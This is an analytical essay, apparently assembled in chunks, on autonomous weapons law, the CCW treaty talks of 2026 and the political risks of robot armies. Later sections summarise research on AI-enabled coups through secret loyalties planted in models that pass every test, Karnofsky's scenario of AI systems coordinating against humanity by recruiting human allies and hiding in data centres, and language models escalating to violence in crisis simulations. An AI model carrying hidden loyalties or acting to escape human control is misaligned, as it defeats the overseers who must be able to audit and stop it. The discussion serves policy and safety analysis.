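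An occupier's duties would be difficult to automate. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting local laws unless absolutely prevented. In the Congo case, the ICJ said that this included protecting inhabitants from violence by others. The Fourth Geneva Convention adds duties concerning food, medical supplies and public health. The experts also thought that the rules of policing should normally apply to the use of force in occupied territory, so the occupier would have to try to arrest a suspected looter, which a robot with a heavy machine gun is badly equipped to do.

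Machines could do some of the work, such as carrying food and evacuating patients. The ICRC's 2025 commentary on the convention accepts that uncrewed medical vehicles can have special protection if they do only medical work. It also allows for witnesses testifying by video. But it requires limits on automated surveillance of detainees, and phone or video calls do not replace their right to family visits.

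An occupier could also leave most of the administration to local officials. The ICRC's experts agreed that it could share authority with them, as long as it kept ultimate responsibility. This is probably the most realistic form of robot occupation, with machines supplying the force and residents running the schools, courts and water supply. The occupier would still need people to give the officials orders, hear complaints and investigate abuses, and the arrangement would fail if the officials refused to cooperate.

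### Who answers for a swarm?

Suppose a group of drones follows a rule like the one V2U drones use, in which the second drone attacks a target if the first one misses. The first drone hits a military truck, but smoke hides the damage. The second drone's software wrongly classifies the strike as a miss, and the drone attacks a minute later, when villagers have come to help the driver. The engineers wrote a sensible rule, the commander chose a lawful area, and nobody chose to attack the villagers.

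The usual reply is that the commander who sent the drones remains responsible. Burak Oktenli, who writes on autonomous systems, argues in *Whose Decision Was It?* (Articles of War, 2026) that the law binds a commander who uses a swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike. People chose the area, accepted the test results and decided to launch the drones.

The objection is that responsibility depends on what the commander could foresee. An artillery officer knows roughly where a shell will land, but a swarm's behaviour is harder to predict because it depends on how its many machines react to one another. Oktenli adds that the more a swarm's success depends on the group, the less can be learned from any one drone's record about whether the operation was lawful. Using a lead drone makes it easier to trace where the decision was made, but every follower repeats the leader's mistakes.

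Foreseeing a risk may not be enough for a conviction. If software picks a wrong target in one attack out of 20, a swarm that makes 20 independent attacks has a 64 percent chance of at least one such mistake. A commander who knows this and launches anyway takes a serious risk with civilians' lives, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent, or awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the court has refused to extend this standard to people who merely foresee a harmful result and accept the risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

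Command responsibility has a lower threshold, making commanders liable if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes. Mako suggests applying it to commanders who deploy weapons with serious, foreseeable defects, but warns that it presupposes control over human subordinates. That objection is hard to overcome, because the doctrine requires someone else to have committed a crime and a robot has no guilty mind, as Rethinking SLIC points out. The doctrine can still apply if a human subordinate commits a crime by launching the swarm and the commander does nothing.

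The legal scholar Paola Gaeta proposes adapting a different doctrine, indirect perpetration, under which a person can be guilty of a crime committed through someone else, even if that other person isn't guilty. This removes one obstacle, but a machine is not a person, and prosecutors would still have to prove the commander's own intent.

The reply is therefore right about who has the duty, but there may be no one who can be punished for breaching it. This gap between duty and punishment is narrower than it seems, because an honest mistake by a human soldier isn't a war crime either. It is widest for commanders who take reckless risks with software they don't understand.

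States are easier to hold responsible in principle, since they answer for what their armed forces do. Mako doubts that courts could attribute a machine's unpredictable act to a state. That seems too pessimistic when the state's own soldiers launched the machine. Victims would still face state immunity and secret evidence, however.

Existing law gives states one chance to deal with the problem in advance, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires them to review new weapons. Oktenli argues that reviewers should be able to say where human judgement enters in each of a swarm's modes. Oktenli also wants tamper-evident records of what the sensors detected and the software's confidence level. Investigators could use these records to find out why the second drone attacked. The records would be less useful if an enemy had spent weeks feeding the swarm false data, because they could be complete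 and consistent but based on that data.

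## Treaty talks and national policy on autonomous weapons

In a weapons review, each state judges its own machines. Since November 2013, governments have also been discussing common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that has 128 parties and, through its protocols, covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They have agreed on a working definition of an autonomous weapon and a non-binding list of possible rules. They have until 2028 to turn the list into an "instrument", but have not agreed whether the instrument will be a treaty.

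### From 2013 to the 2026 report

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles.

CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. At the 2021 Review Conference, most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks on "possible measures".

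In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the argument over the definition concerned the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on systems that can identify "and/or" select a target and engage it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A 2025 draft mentioned only selecting and engaging, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of that session. By December 2025 the draft required all three. Under that wording, a weapon may fall outside the definition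 if a person has already identified every target and the software only chooses among them.

A few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the final wording. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function.

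In den Bosch also distinguished between giving a machine a category of targets in advance, such as tanks, and giving it a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A machine that decides which targets in a category to attack is still an autonomous weapon. By implication, a weapon that can attack only the specific group is not autonomous.

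Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

### What the elements would ban and regulate

At a preparatory meeting the following week, France described the adopted report as a two-part approach, prohibiting some systems and regulating others, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The drafts contain more detail on what this could mean.

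The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons are allowed only under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For this, states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build it to deactivate or destroy itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

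This standard does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could meet it before launch by limiting the weapons to a small area and a short time, much as in the earlier example of drones that may attack armour only inside a defined corridor.

The adopted report is weaker than the drafts. A revision of 3 September removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other issues. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on further changes. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or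 traceability. France said that limits on a system changing its own mission parameters were also missing.

The surviving text includes the definition, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war, and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgement. Italy noted that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly", which leaves room for disagreement about how indirect the control may be.

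Before the September session, the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026) had called for two stricter rules. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carries soldiers is a riskier target, because it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

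The July draft contained neither rule. Under both rules, an autonomous anti-tank drone could still be legal, but an autonomous machine sent into a trench to replace infantry would not be, because it is meant to attack people.

### The November 2026 conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

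Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. The talks ended at about 4:45 a.m. on 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", Yeni Şafak reports.

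The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument, which could still be a binding protocol, and recommend its legal status. This is more than the parties agreed to in 2021, when they asked only for "possible measures". But the parties must adopt the result by consensus, so the states that blocked a negotiating mandate this year can also block a treaty in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. But it fell short of António Guterres's goal. The UN Secretary-General had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate". Austria had warned in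 September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution that called for completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Neither vote obliges states to negotiate or give up any weapon.

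### Ways around the consensus rule

Article 8 of the convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 parties. By September, 70 parties had expressed support for moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch.

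But a party that wants negotiations may not want to force them on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way that states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus. Opponents who lost the vote on holding a conference could therefore still attend and probably block the result.

The other option is a treaty made outside the CCW, like the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Its supporters could write stricter rules and adopt them by a vote, but neither Russia nor the United States joined either ban. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but opposes moving the talks elsewhere, because only the CCW brings the major military powers together with everyone else.

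In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which has never joined it. They might be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that Russia kept. A treaty negotiated outside the current talks would have the least effect on the armies most likely to use such weapons, but it could still discourage companies from selling them and banks from financing them.

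### What five governments want

Russia argues that existing law applies in full and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At the September meeting, its delegation said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia also wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

The United States has objected more to particular wording. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, it refused to accept the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In September it praised the report's paragraphs on "control and human judgment", a phrase in which "human" describes only the judgement. It wants several more years of technical work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its lawyers have a fair point that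 states belong to different treaties, so a sentence that restates the law for one country could create a new duty for another. But several more years of technical work would postpone any new limits.

China's position is less clear. Human Rights Watch listed it in 2021 among the countries calling for new law, but only on the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave China free to develop them. A 2018 Chinese position paper defined the weapons very narrowly. They had to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn by themselves. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, so banning it would barely restrict China. In September 2026 China supported further rules and a mandate that all parties could accept.

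Israel opposed negotiations on binding rules in 2021 and 2026. In earlier sessions, its delegates argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise. As a major arms exporter, Israel also has a commercial reason to avoid restrictions.

Ukraine has reasons both to oppose and to support limits on autonomous weapons. It is short of soldiers, and its operators often lose contact with their drones within minutes, so an early ban on autonomous attacks would hurt it badly if Russia ignored the ban. But it also suffers attacks by Russian drones that no operator can recall. Because people still choose most of Ukraine's targets, a rule that allowed autonomous guidance on the final approach but restricted machines that search for people to attack would constrain its present forces only slightly, though it might constrain the forces Ukraine wants in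 a few years much more.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Anthropic dispute

Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued on 25 January 2023, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. Sari (2026), a legal study of target selection, still cites the 2023 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban them. The department can rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

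Early in 2026, a public dispute began over who sets the limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prohibited Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The department pressed the company to change its terms. Varella quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk".

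Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Varella reports that it bars the department from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If that wording is accurate, it adds little to the department's existing rules. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which need not mean human control of each attack, and the restriction would cover fewer uses if the department relaxed its policy.

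The dispute matters less for small drones than the publicity suggests. Russia's V2U reportedly uses widely available recognition software, so no AI company could stop its use by changing a contract. Company rules could have more effect on systems that plan attacks for many machines, because the most capable models might be hard to replace in that role.

### Three machines under the draft rules

Remotely operated ground robots are the easiest to classify. The operator of the Droid that guarded a crossroads for 45 days decided when to fire, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon on that mission. Software that steers around holes or steadies the gun doesn't change that classification, because it doesn't identify, select and engage targets.

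Adding a mode that does all three might make the robot an autonomous weapon, even if its operator never turned that mode on. The chair explains that any system with the capability counts whenever someone uses the system.

The second case is an FPV drone that loses its link after the pilot has marked a tank. If the software can only follow that tank, a person has identified and selected the target, so the drone falls outside the definition even though nobody can call off the attack. The December draft's rule on deactivation would not apply, because it covers only autonomous weapons. If the tank drives behind a tree and the software locks on to a tractor instead, the drone has in effect changed targets by mistake. The chair's explanation does not settle whether a capacity for such mistakes counts as a capability to select.

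The answer is less clear for a drone that can also search for targets itself. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the expert group, discusses a missile that can recognise tanks. Under US definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a particular tank and autonomous when it loiters and selects one itself. The new definition seems to treat it as autonomous in both cases, because its capability is the same. But a state could argue that the exception for specific targets depends on what the operator chose for that launch. If the stricter reading prevails, one software update could make thousands of ordinary attack drones count as autonomous weapons.

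A swarm that divides targets among its members could fall inside or outside the definition. Suppose an operator marks ten trucks, and the drones decide among themselves which will attack each one. A person has determined the specific group of trucks, so the swarm appears to fall outside the definition, at least if it can't search for others. If an eleventh truck joins the convoy after launch, nobody has determined that it belongs to the group. The drones would have to tell it apart from the other ten and ignore it.

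If an operator marks an area and tells the drones to attack any armoured vehicle in it, the swarm is an autonomous weapon, but it would not automatically be illegal. Under the December draft, the commander would have to limit the area, time, target types and number of attacks, and be able to anticipate the effects. A limit of one attack per drone would still allow a swarm of 100 to make 100 attacks, so negotiators would need to set limits for the whole swarm. They could treat it as a single system because the draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons".

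If V2Us without modems do choose their own targets, the December draft would call for them to deactivate or destroy themselves, because no operator could switch them off in flight.

### What inspectors would have to examine

Arms inspectors traditionally count objects such as missiles and launchers. But a drone that waits for a pilot to choose a target can have the same camera and processor as one that chooses its own, so inspectors may not be able to tell them apart by looking. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no inspection system, so states would have to create one.

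Inspectors would first need the permitted software, including the source code, the trained recognition model and the settings that determine whether a machine can attack without approval. They would have to test it with the radio link cut, since a banned mode might start only then. They could then take machines at random from a state's stock and compare the digital fingerprint of the software on each with that of the permitted version. Any change to the files would change the fingerprint.

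Inspectors could look for banned software by checking a manageable sample of machines. If 1 percent of a large stock carried it, checking 300 machines would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did. But a unit could install different software after inspectors left. Ukraine's front-line workshops already change the software on the robots they receive, so inspectors would also need access to workshops and records of every update.

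They would also need records from combat showing who marked each target, when the link failed and what the software did next. The final report does not mention traceability, which makes such records harder to demand. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation suggested requiring weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. A state's own reviewers could test for that, but outsiders could check the result only if the state showed them how it had tested the weapon.

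States are unlikely to disclose much about their autonomous weapons. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said on the record that nothing in it should require countries to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. States also have a military reason for secrecy, because an enemy who obtained the recognition software could learn how to fool it.

Captured drones can provide some evidence without their owner's cooperation. Captured V2Us had no modems, so an operator could not have approved their attacks in flight. Finding a modem would prove much less, because the drone may have attacked without using it.

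## What robot armies could change in politics, and which rules would address it

Treaty negotiators have concentrated on how a weapon selects its targets in a war. Critics also worry that robot armies would make wars easier to start, help someone seize a government, or escape human control. Some of these dangers require only machines that can kill, which armies already have, while others require machines that can hold ground, at least for a while.

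### Wars with fewer dead soldiers

Leaders can lose office when a war kills their own country's soldiers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes these deaths as a political barrier to war that autonomous weapons would lower. A reader of *Automating the Kill Chain*, an essay about military robots, commented that "flag-draped coffins end presidencies", while wasted defence spending leads to opinion pieces.

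The United States has already used the safety of its own forces as a legal argument. On 2 September 2025 it began bombing boats that it said carried drugs, and by 2 November it had killed 65 people in 15 strikes. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. As the deadline approached, an official argued that the law did not apply because the strikes came largely from uncrewed aircraft and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*.

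Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* rejects this argument. Earlier presidents reported cruise-missile strikes as hostilities even though the strikes put no Americans at risk. The Obama administration made a similar argument about Libya in 2011, and members of both parties in Congress opposed it. The 2025 case is good evidence that uncrewed weapons can weaken a legislature's control over war. It doesn't show that the strikes depended on drones, since the boats could hardly have threatened a fighter jet either.

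The evidence that drones make the public more willing to support force is weaker than people often assume. Several surveys found that people support an attack more readily if drones carry it out. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that the choice of weapon had told respondents something about the conflict, such as how dangerous it would be for ground troops. In three experiments, they told respondents that the weather had determined whether drones or troops were used, and support no longer differed. But a question about one attack can't show how voters would react to a year of casualties.

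Leaders' behaviour matters more than voters' first reactions. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, studied leaders' behaviour through war games, surveys and historical cases, and concludes that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

The main reply is that robots save soldiers' lives. An essay from the Hoover Institution points out that no officer has to write a letter of condolence when a robot is destroyed. Robots could also save civilians, because a commander who risks losing only a machine can hold fire until the situation is clearer. Casualties restrain the victim of an invasion as well as the invader. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and robots help it keep fighting a larger country.

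Robots could reduce deaths in each war but increase total deaths by making wars more frequent. Suppose a typical war kills 10,000 soldiers and 10,000 civilians, and robots prevent 80 percent of the soldiers' deaths. Each war would then kill 12,000 people instead of 20,000, so total deaths would rise if robots made such wars more than two-thirds more frequent. Nobody has a good enough estimate of that increase to settle the question.

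Air strikes and raids require only robots that can kill. To conquer another country, an army still has to send infantry to hold the territory it takes, so the risk of casualties discourages wars of conquest. Robots that could hold ground would weaken that deterrent.

### Soldiers who refuse orders

A coup needs people to carry it out, and they may refuse. In August 1991, for example, a Soviet special-forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. If robots replaced soldiers and obeyed whoever controlled them, a plotter would have far fewer people to persuade.

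Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought develop this argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take power:

- A head of state or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots built with those systems might pass every test and obey the plotter later.
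- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist them.

Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a robot force could be dangerous long before it replaced a whole army. *Automating the Kill Chain* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who worries that even democratic governments might turn such weapons "against their own people to seize power".

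However, human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. In Beijing in June 1989, enough of them obeyed orders for the army to clear the streets around Tiananmen Square by force. Soldiers also carry out coups. A robot that reliably refused unlawful orders would be safer than a conscript who obeys them out of fear or a colonel who wants to seize power.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that auditors check them for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

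A rule that robots must refuse unlawful orders would be hard to apply in a constitutional crisis. If two people claim to have won an election, each will call the other's orders unlawful. The robots would need a further rule about whose orders to follow, such as those of whoever the constitutional court recognises, and a plotter would then try to gain control of the court. Keeping the robots out of such disputes would be safer, but an elected government would then have to defend itself without them.

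Today's robots still require human cooperation. The attack at Lyptsi took up to three people per machine, any of whom could have refused. But if robots let a leader use 100 people instead of 10,000, finding enough loyal ones becomes much easier.

A coup requires holding only a few buildings for a few days. This is a more realistic task for robots than holding a front, since one robot with a machine gun, serviced by a crew, has reportedly guarded a crossroads for 45 days. It would be much harder if troops loyal to the government had drones of their own. Lasting repression also requires policing. Today's robots are little help with that, though AI surveillance could help identify who is organising the opposition.

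### Cheap drones as weapons of mass destruction

*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that small autonomous drones could soon threaten whole cities, mainly because killing civilians is technically easier than fighting an army. Battlefield software still needs human help to pick out enemy targets, but an attacker who doesn't care who dies can skip most of that work. The author argues that the remaining technology exists or very nearly does, and that mass production will make it cheap.

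The author expects the buyers to be rogue states and terrorist groups more than great powers, which already have nuclear weapons. Drones might appeal to a weaker state as a deterrent, because chemical weapons are hard to spread over a city and biological weapons can infect the country that uses them. Drones would be easier to confine to one place.

One commenter replied that identifying targets would remain the critical limit. Armies that want to kill everybody in an area can already do so with methods such as ordinary bombing and siege. Armies usually want to kill only combatants who are mixed in with civilians they want to protect, and indiscriminate drones can't do that. The author accepted this for most wars but not for terrorism and deterrence, where threatening civilians is the purpose. The author added that even if software learns to tell people apart, drones that can't will always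 be cheaper. The author calls this price difference a "targeting tax" and fears that it will push makers towards the cruder weapon.

Another commenter pointed out that international law and norms already forbid using conventional weapons in this way. Those rules would restrain some states, but the essay is mostly about people who would ignore them.

Defenders could use jamming, interceptors, nets and electromagnetic weapons. The essay argues that these can protect particular sites but not an entire city, because buildings block sight lines and people need to move around. This is plausible, but the essay gives no test of an attack or a defence at the scale of a city. It also reports that three-quarters of today's drones never reach their targets.

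The argument about deterrence is weaker. According to the essay, chemical weapons are poor deterrents partly because using them invites extreme retaliation, but a mass drone attack on a city would surely invite it too. A government that expected such retaliation would gain little from building the drones. A terrorist group with no territory to lose might not be deterred.

Machines that can kill are enough to create this danger. Without holding or governing an area, they could make its streets too dangerous for residents to use.

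### Untested forces and fast reactions

*Drone Wars Endgame* warned that states are more likely to fight when they misjudge their relative strength. Robot forces could make such mistakes common, because few have fought one another and a software update can suddenly change how well they perform. Governments would also hide their best software, so each would have to guess what the others had.

Robots might be easier to assess than human soldiers, because they have no morale and an army can test cheap ones with live ammunition. In 2022 many governments misjudged Ukraine's will to fight more than its equipment. But thousands of robots may share a flaw that only the enemy has found, so they could all fail in the same way at the same moment, which human units seldom do.

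The speed of automatic attacks could turn a small clash into a war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which two countries' border drones attack automatically whenever the other side crosses a fixed line. One attack crosses the other country's line and sets off a larger response, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares this kind of escalation to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in one important market helped prices recover during the crash of May 2010, but two armies at war have no shared system that could halt them both.

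The best evidence suggests that shooting down a drone is less likely to provoke retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft, at least in single incidents. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), national-security professionals played through crises that differed only in which of the two the enemy shot down. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi 2026), citing a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports that every team chose to retaliate for the crewed aircraft, while none proposed retaliatory strikes for the drone. Russia and Iran have also shot down American drones without provoking the military strikes that a pilot's death might have.

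This suggests that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. However, people made the decisions in those games and had time to think, so the games did not test fleets that return fire by themselves. A robot's mistake may also cause more anger than the loss of a robot. Shulman reports in *Of Arms and Algorithms* that, in another of Lin-Greenberg's studies, experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI error killed their troops than when a human analyst's error did.

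Putting AI in charge of larger decisions could be even riskier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. All these models are now out of date, and they played leaders rather than controlling drones, so the results are a reason to test current systems but don't predict how those systems would behave.

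*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fast, numerous autonomous weapons could destroy command centres or nuclear weapons before their owner could respond. A state that feared this might fire first. Operation Spiderweb is a partial test, because the Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, but it also has missiles on land and in submarines, which would be much harder for small drones to reach.

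A government under such pressure might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that several countries have given assurances against this, but that these probably do not settle the matter for every nuclear power. It also repeats a warning that, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

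Any machine that can kill could cause accidental escalation, but robots that hold ground could also weaken deterrence. Countries sometimes station a few soldiers with an ally, partly because killing them would draw the soldiers' country into the war. If governments react to lost robots as Lin-Greenberg's players reacted to lost drones, a robot garrison would be a much weaker deterrent. An enemy might attack it in the mistaken belief that there would be no response.

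### An AI system that could do without people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinated against humanity, leaving aside why they would want to. Using one published forecast, he estimates that the computers needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

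Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the AI systems by switching off the computers, because the systems might first recruit or threaten human allies, who would rent property and servers for them. They might also hide their work inside a company's own data centre. If armies had already given them control of drones and other weapons, they could defend a site. A balance of power among AI companies would not help if the systems on all sides cooperated, though that is a large assumption.

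AI systems that won such a conflict would still need people to keep the machines running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how long that dependence would last. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

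Robots would have to stop depending on people for several things, some more urgent than others. Data centres need electricity every second, so robots would first have to run and guard power stations and the lines from them. Next, they would have to take over repairs. Lee doubts that a humanoid robot is economical if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. At that rate, about 143,000 of a million robots would break down every day. Chip factories and mines could stop for longer because existing computers would keep working for years, but without new chips and materials the AI systems could not replace their hardware or grow.

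Knowledge may be as hard to replace as labour. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

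If the last of these dependencies disappeared, growth could be very fast. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, a robot force would grow from 20,000 machines to 640,000 in five years. The estimate applies only after full automation, which Lee thinks will take decades.

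AI systems might not need to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra and Lee also discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work on an AI system's instructions. Cotra thinks a few thousand of these workers might be enough to sustain a large AI population, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions and expects people to refuse. Robots that could hold ground would matter most in this scenario, because they could force people to work and stop others from reaching the power switch. AI systems that could only kill would have much less control over the people they still needed.

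This danger also overlaps with that of coups. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it easy for the AI to keep that power, since the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily have people supervise it.

### How far each rule would help

If states obeyed them, six possible rules would reduce these dangers by very different amounts. These are rough judgements.

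| Rule | Easier wars | Coups and repression | Mass killing | Accidental war | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over attacks | Little | Little | Some | Much | Some |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Limits on numbers | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Export controls | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
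| Lawful-order safeguards | Some | Much | Little | Little | Some |
| Divided control of software | Little | Much | Little | Little | Some |

Requiring human control over attacks is the best protection against a chain of automatic responses, because it gives someone a chance to stop the chain. But the requirement would not prevent a coup, since the person in control can be the coup leader. A general who personally approves every shot at the presidential guard has complied with it. It also would not prevent wars from becoming easier to start, since a leader can order air strikes and have a person approve each one.

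If a separate operator has to approve each attack, the rule also makes coups and massacres harder to organise, because more people could refuse. Few could refuse if the rule lets one commander approve an area and a time limit for 1,000 machines. But requiring approval for each attack would make the force more expensive and easier to jam, so armies have good reasons to prefer the looser version.

The November 2026 mandate may not address repression at all. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies to armed conflicts, and its amended text excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless states gave the new instrument a wider scope, it would not cover police robots that fired on protesters.

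A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the cheapest option, a drone that attacks anyone it detects. The ban could reduce mass killing by keeping such drones out of government stocks, where terrorists might steal or buy them. It would not stop remotely operated robots from shooting people, and two automated fleets could still start a war by destroying each other's drones and radars.

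Limits on numbers would work better for large ground robots than for small drones, which factories make by the million. Such limits would make conquest and surprise attacks harder. But a limit high enough for national defence would still allow enough robots for a coup, since even 2,000 armed robots would outnumber the soldiers in several battalions.

Export controls are hard to design for cheap weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that many uncrewed systems use commercial parts and relatively simple AI models, so rules aimed at the most advanced models would miss them. The paper proposes judging a system by its effect, such as whether it lets an attacker destroy expensive equipment at a small fraction of its cost. This test describes the danger better, but a customs officer can't apply it to a shipment of motors and cameras. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* also argues that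 controls probably wouldn't work, because a buyer can claim a civilian or ordinary military use. Controls might still slow down a small group that needs thousands of drones, but they don't protect people from their own government.

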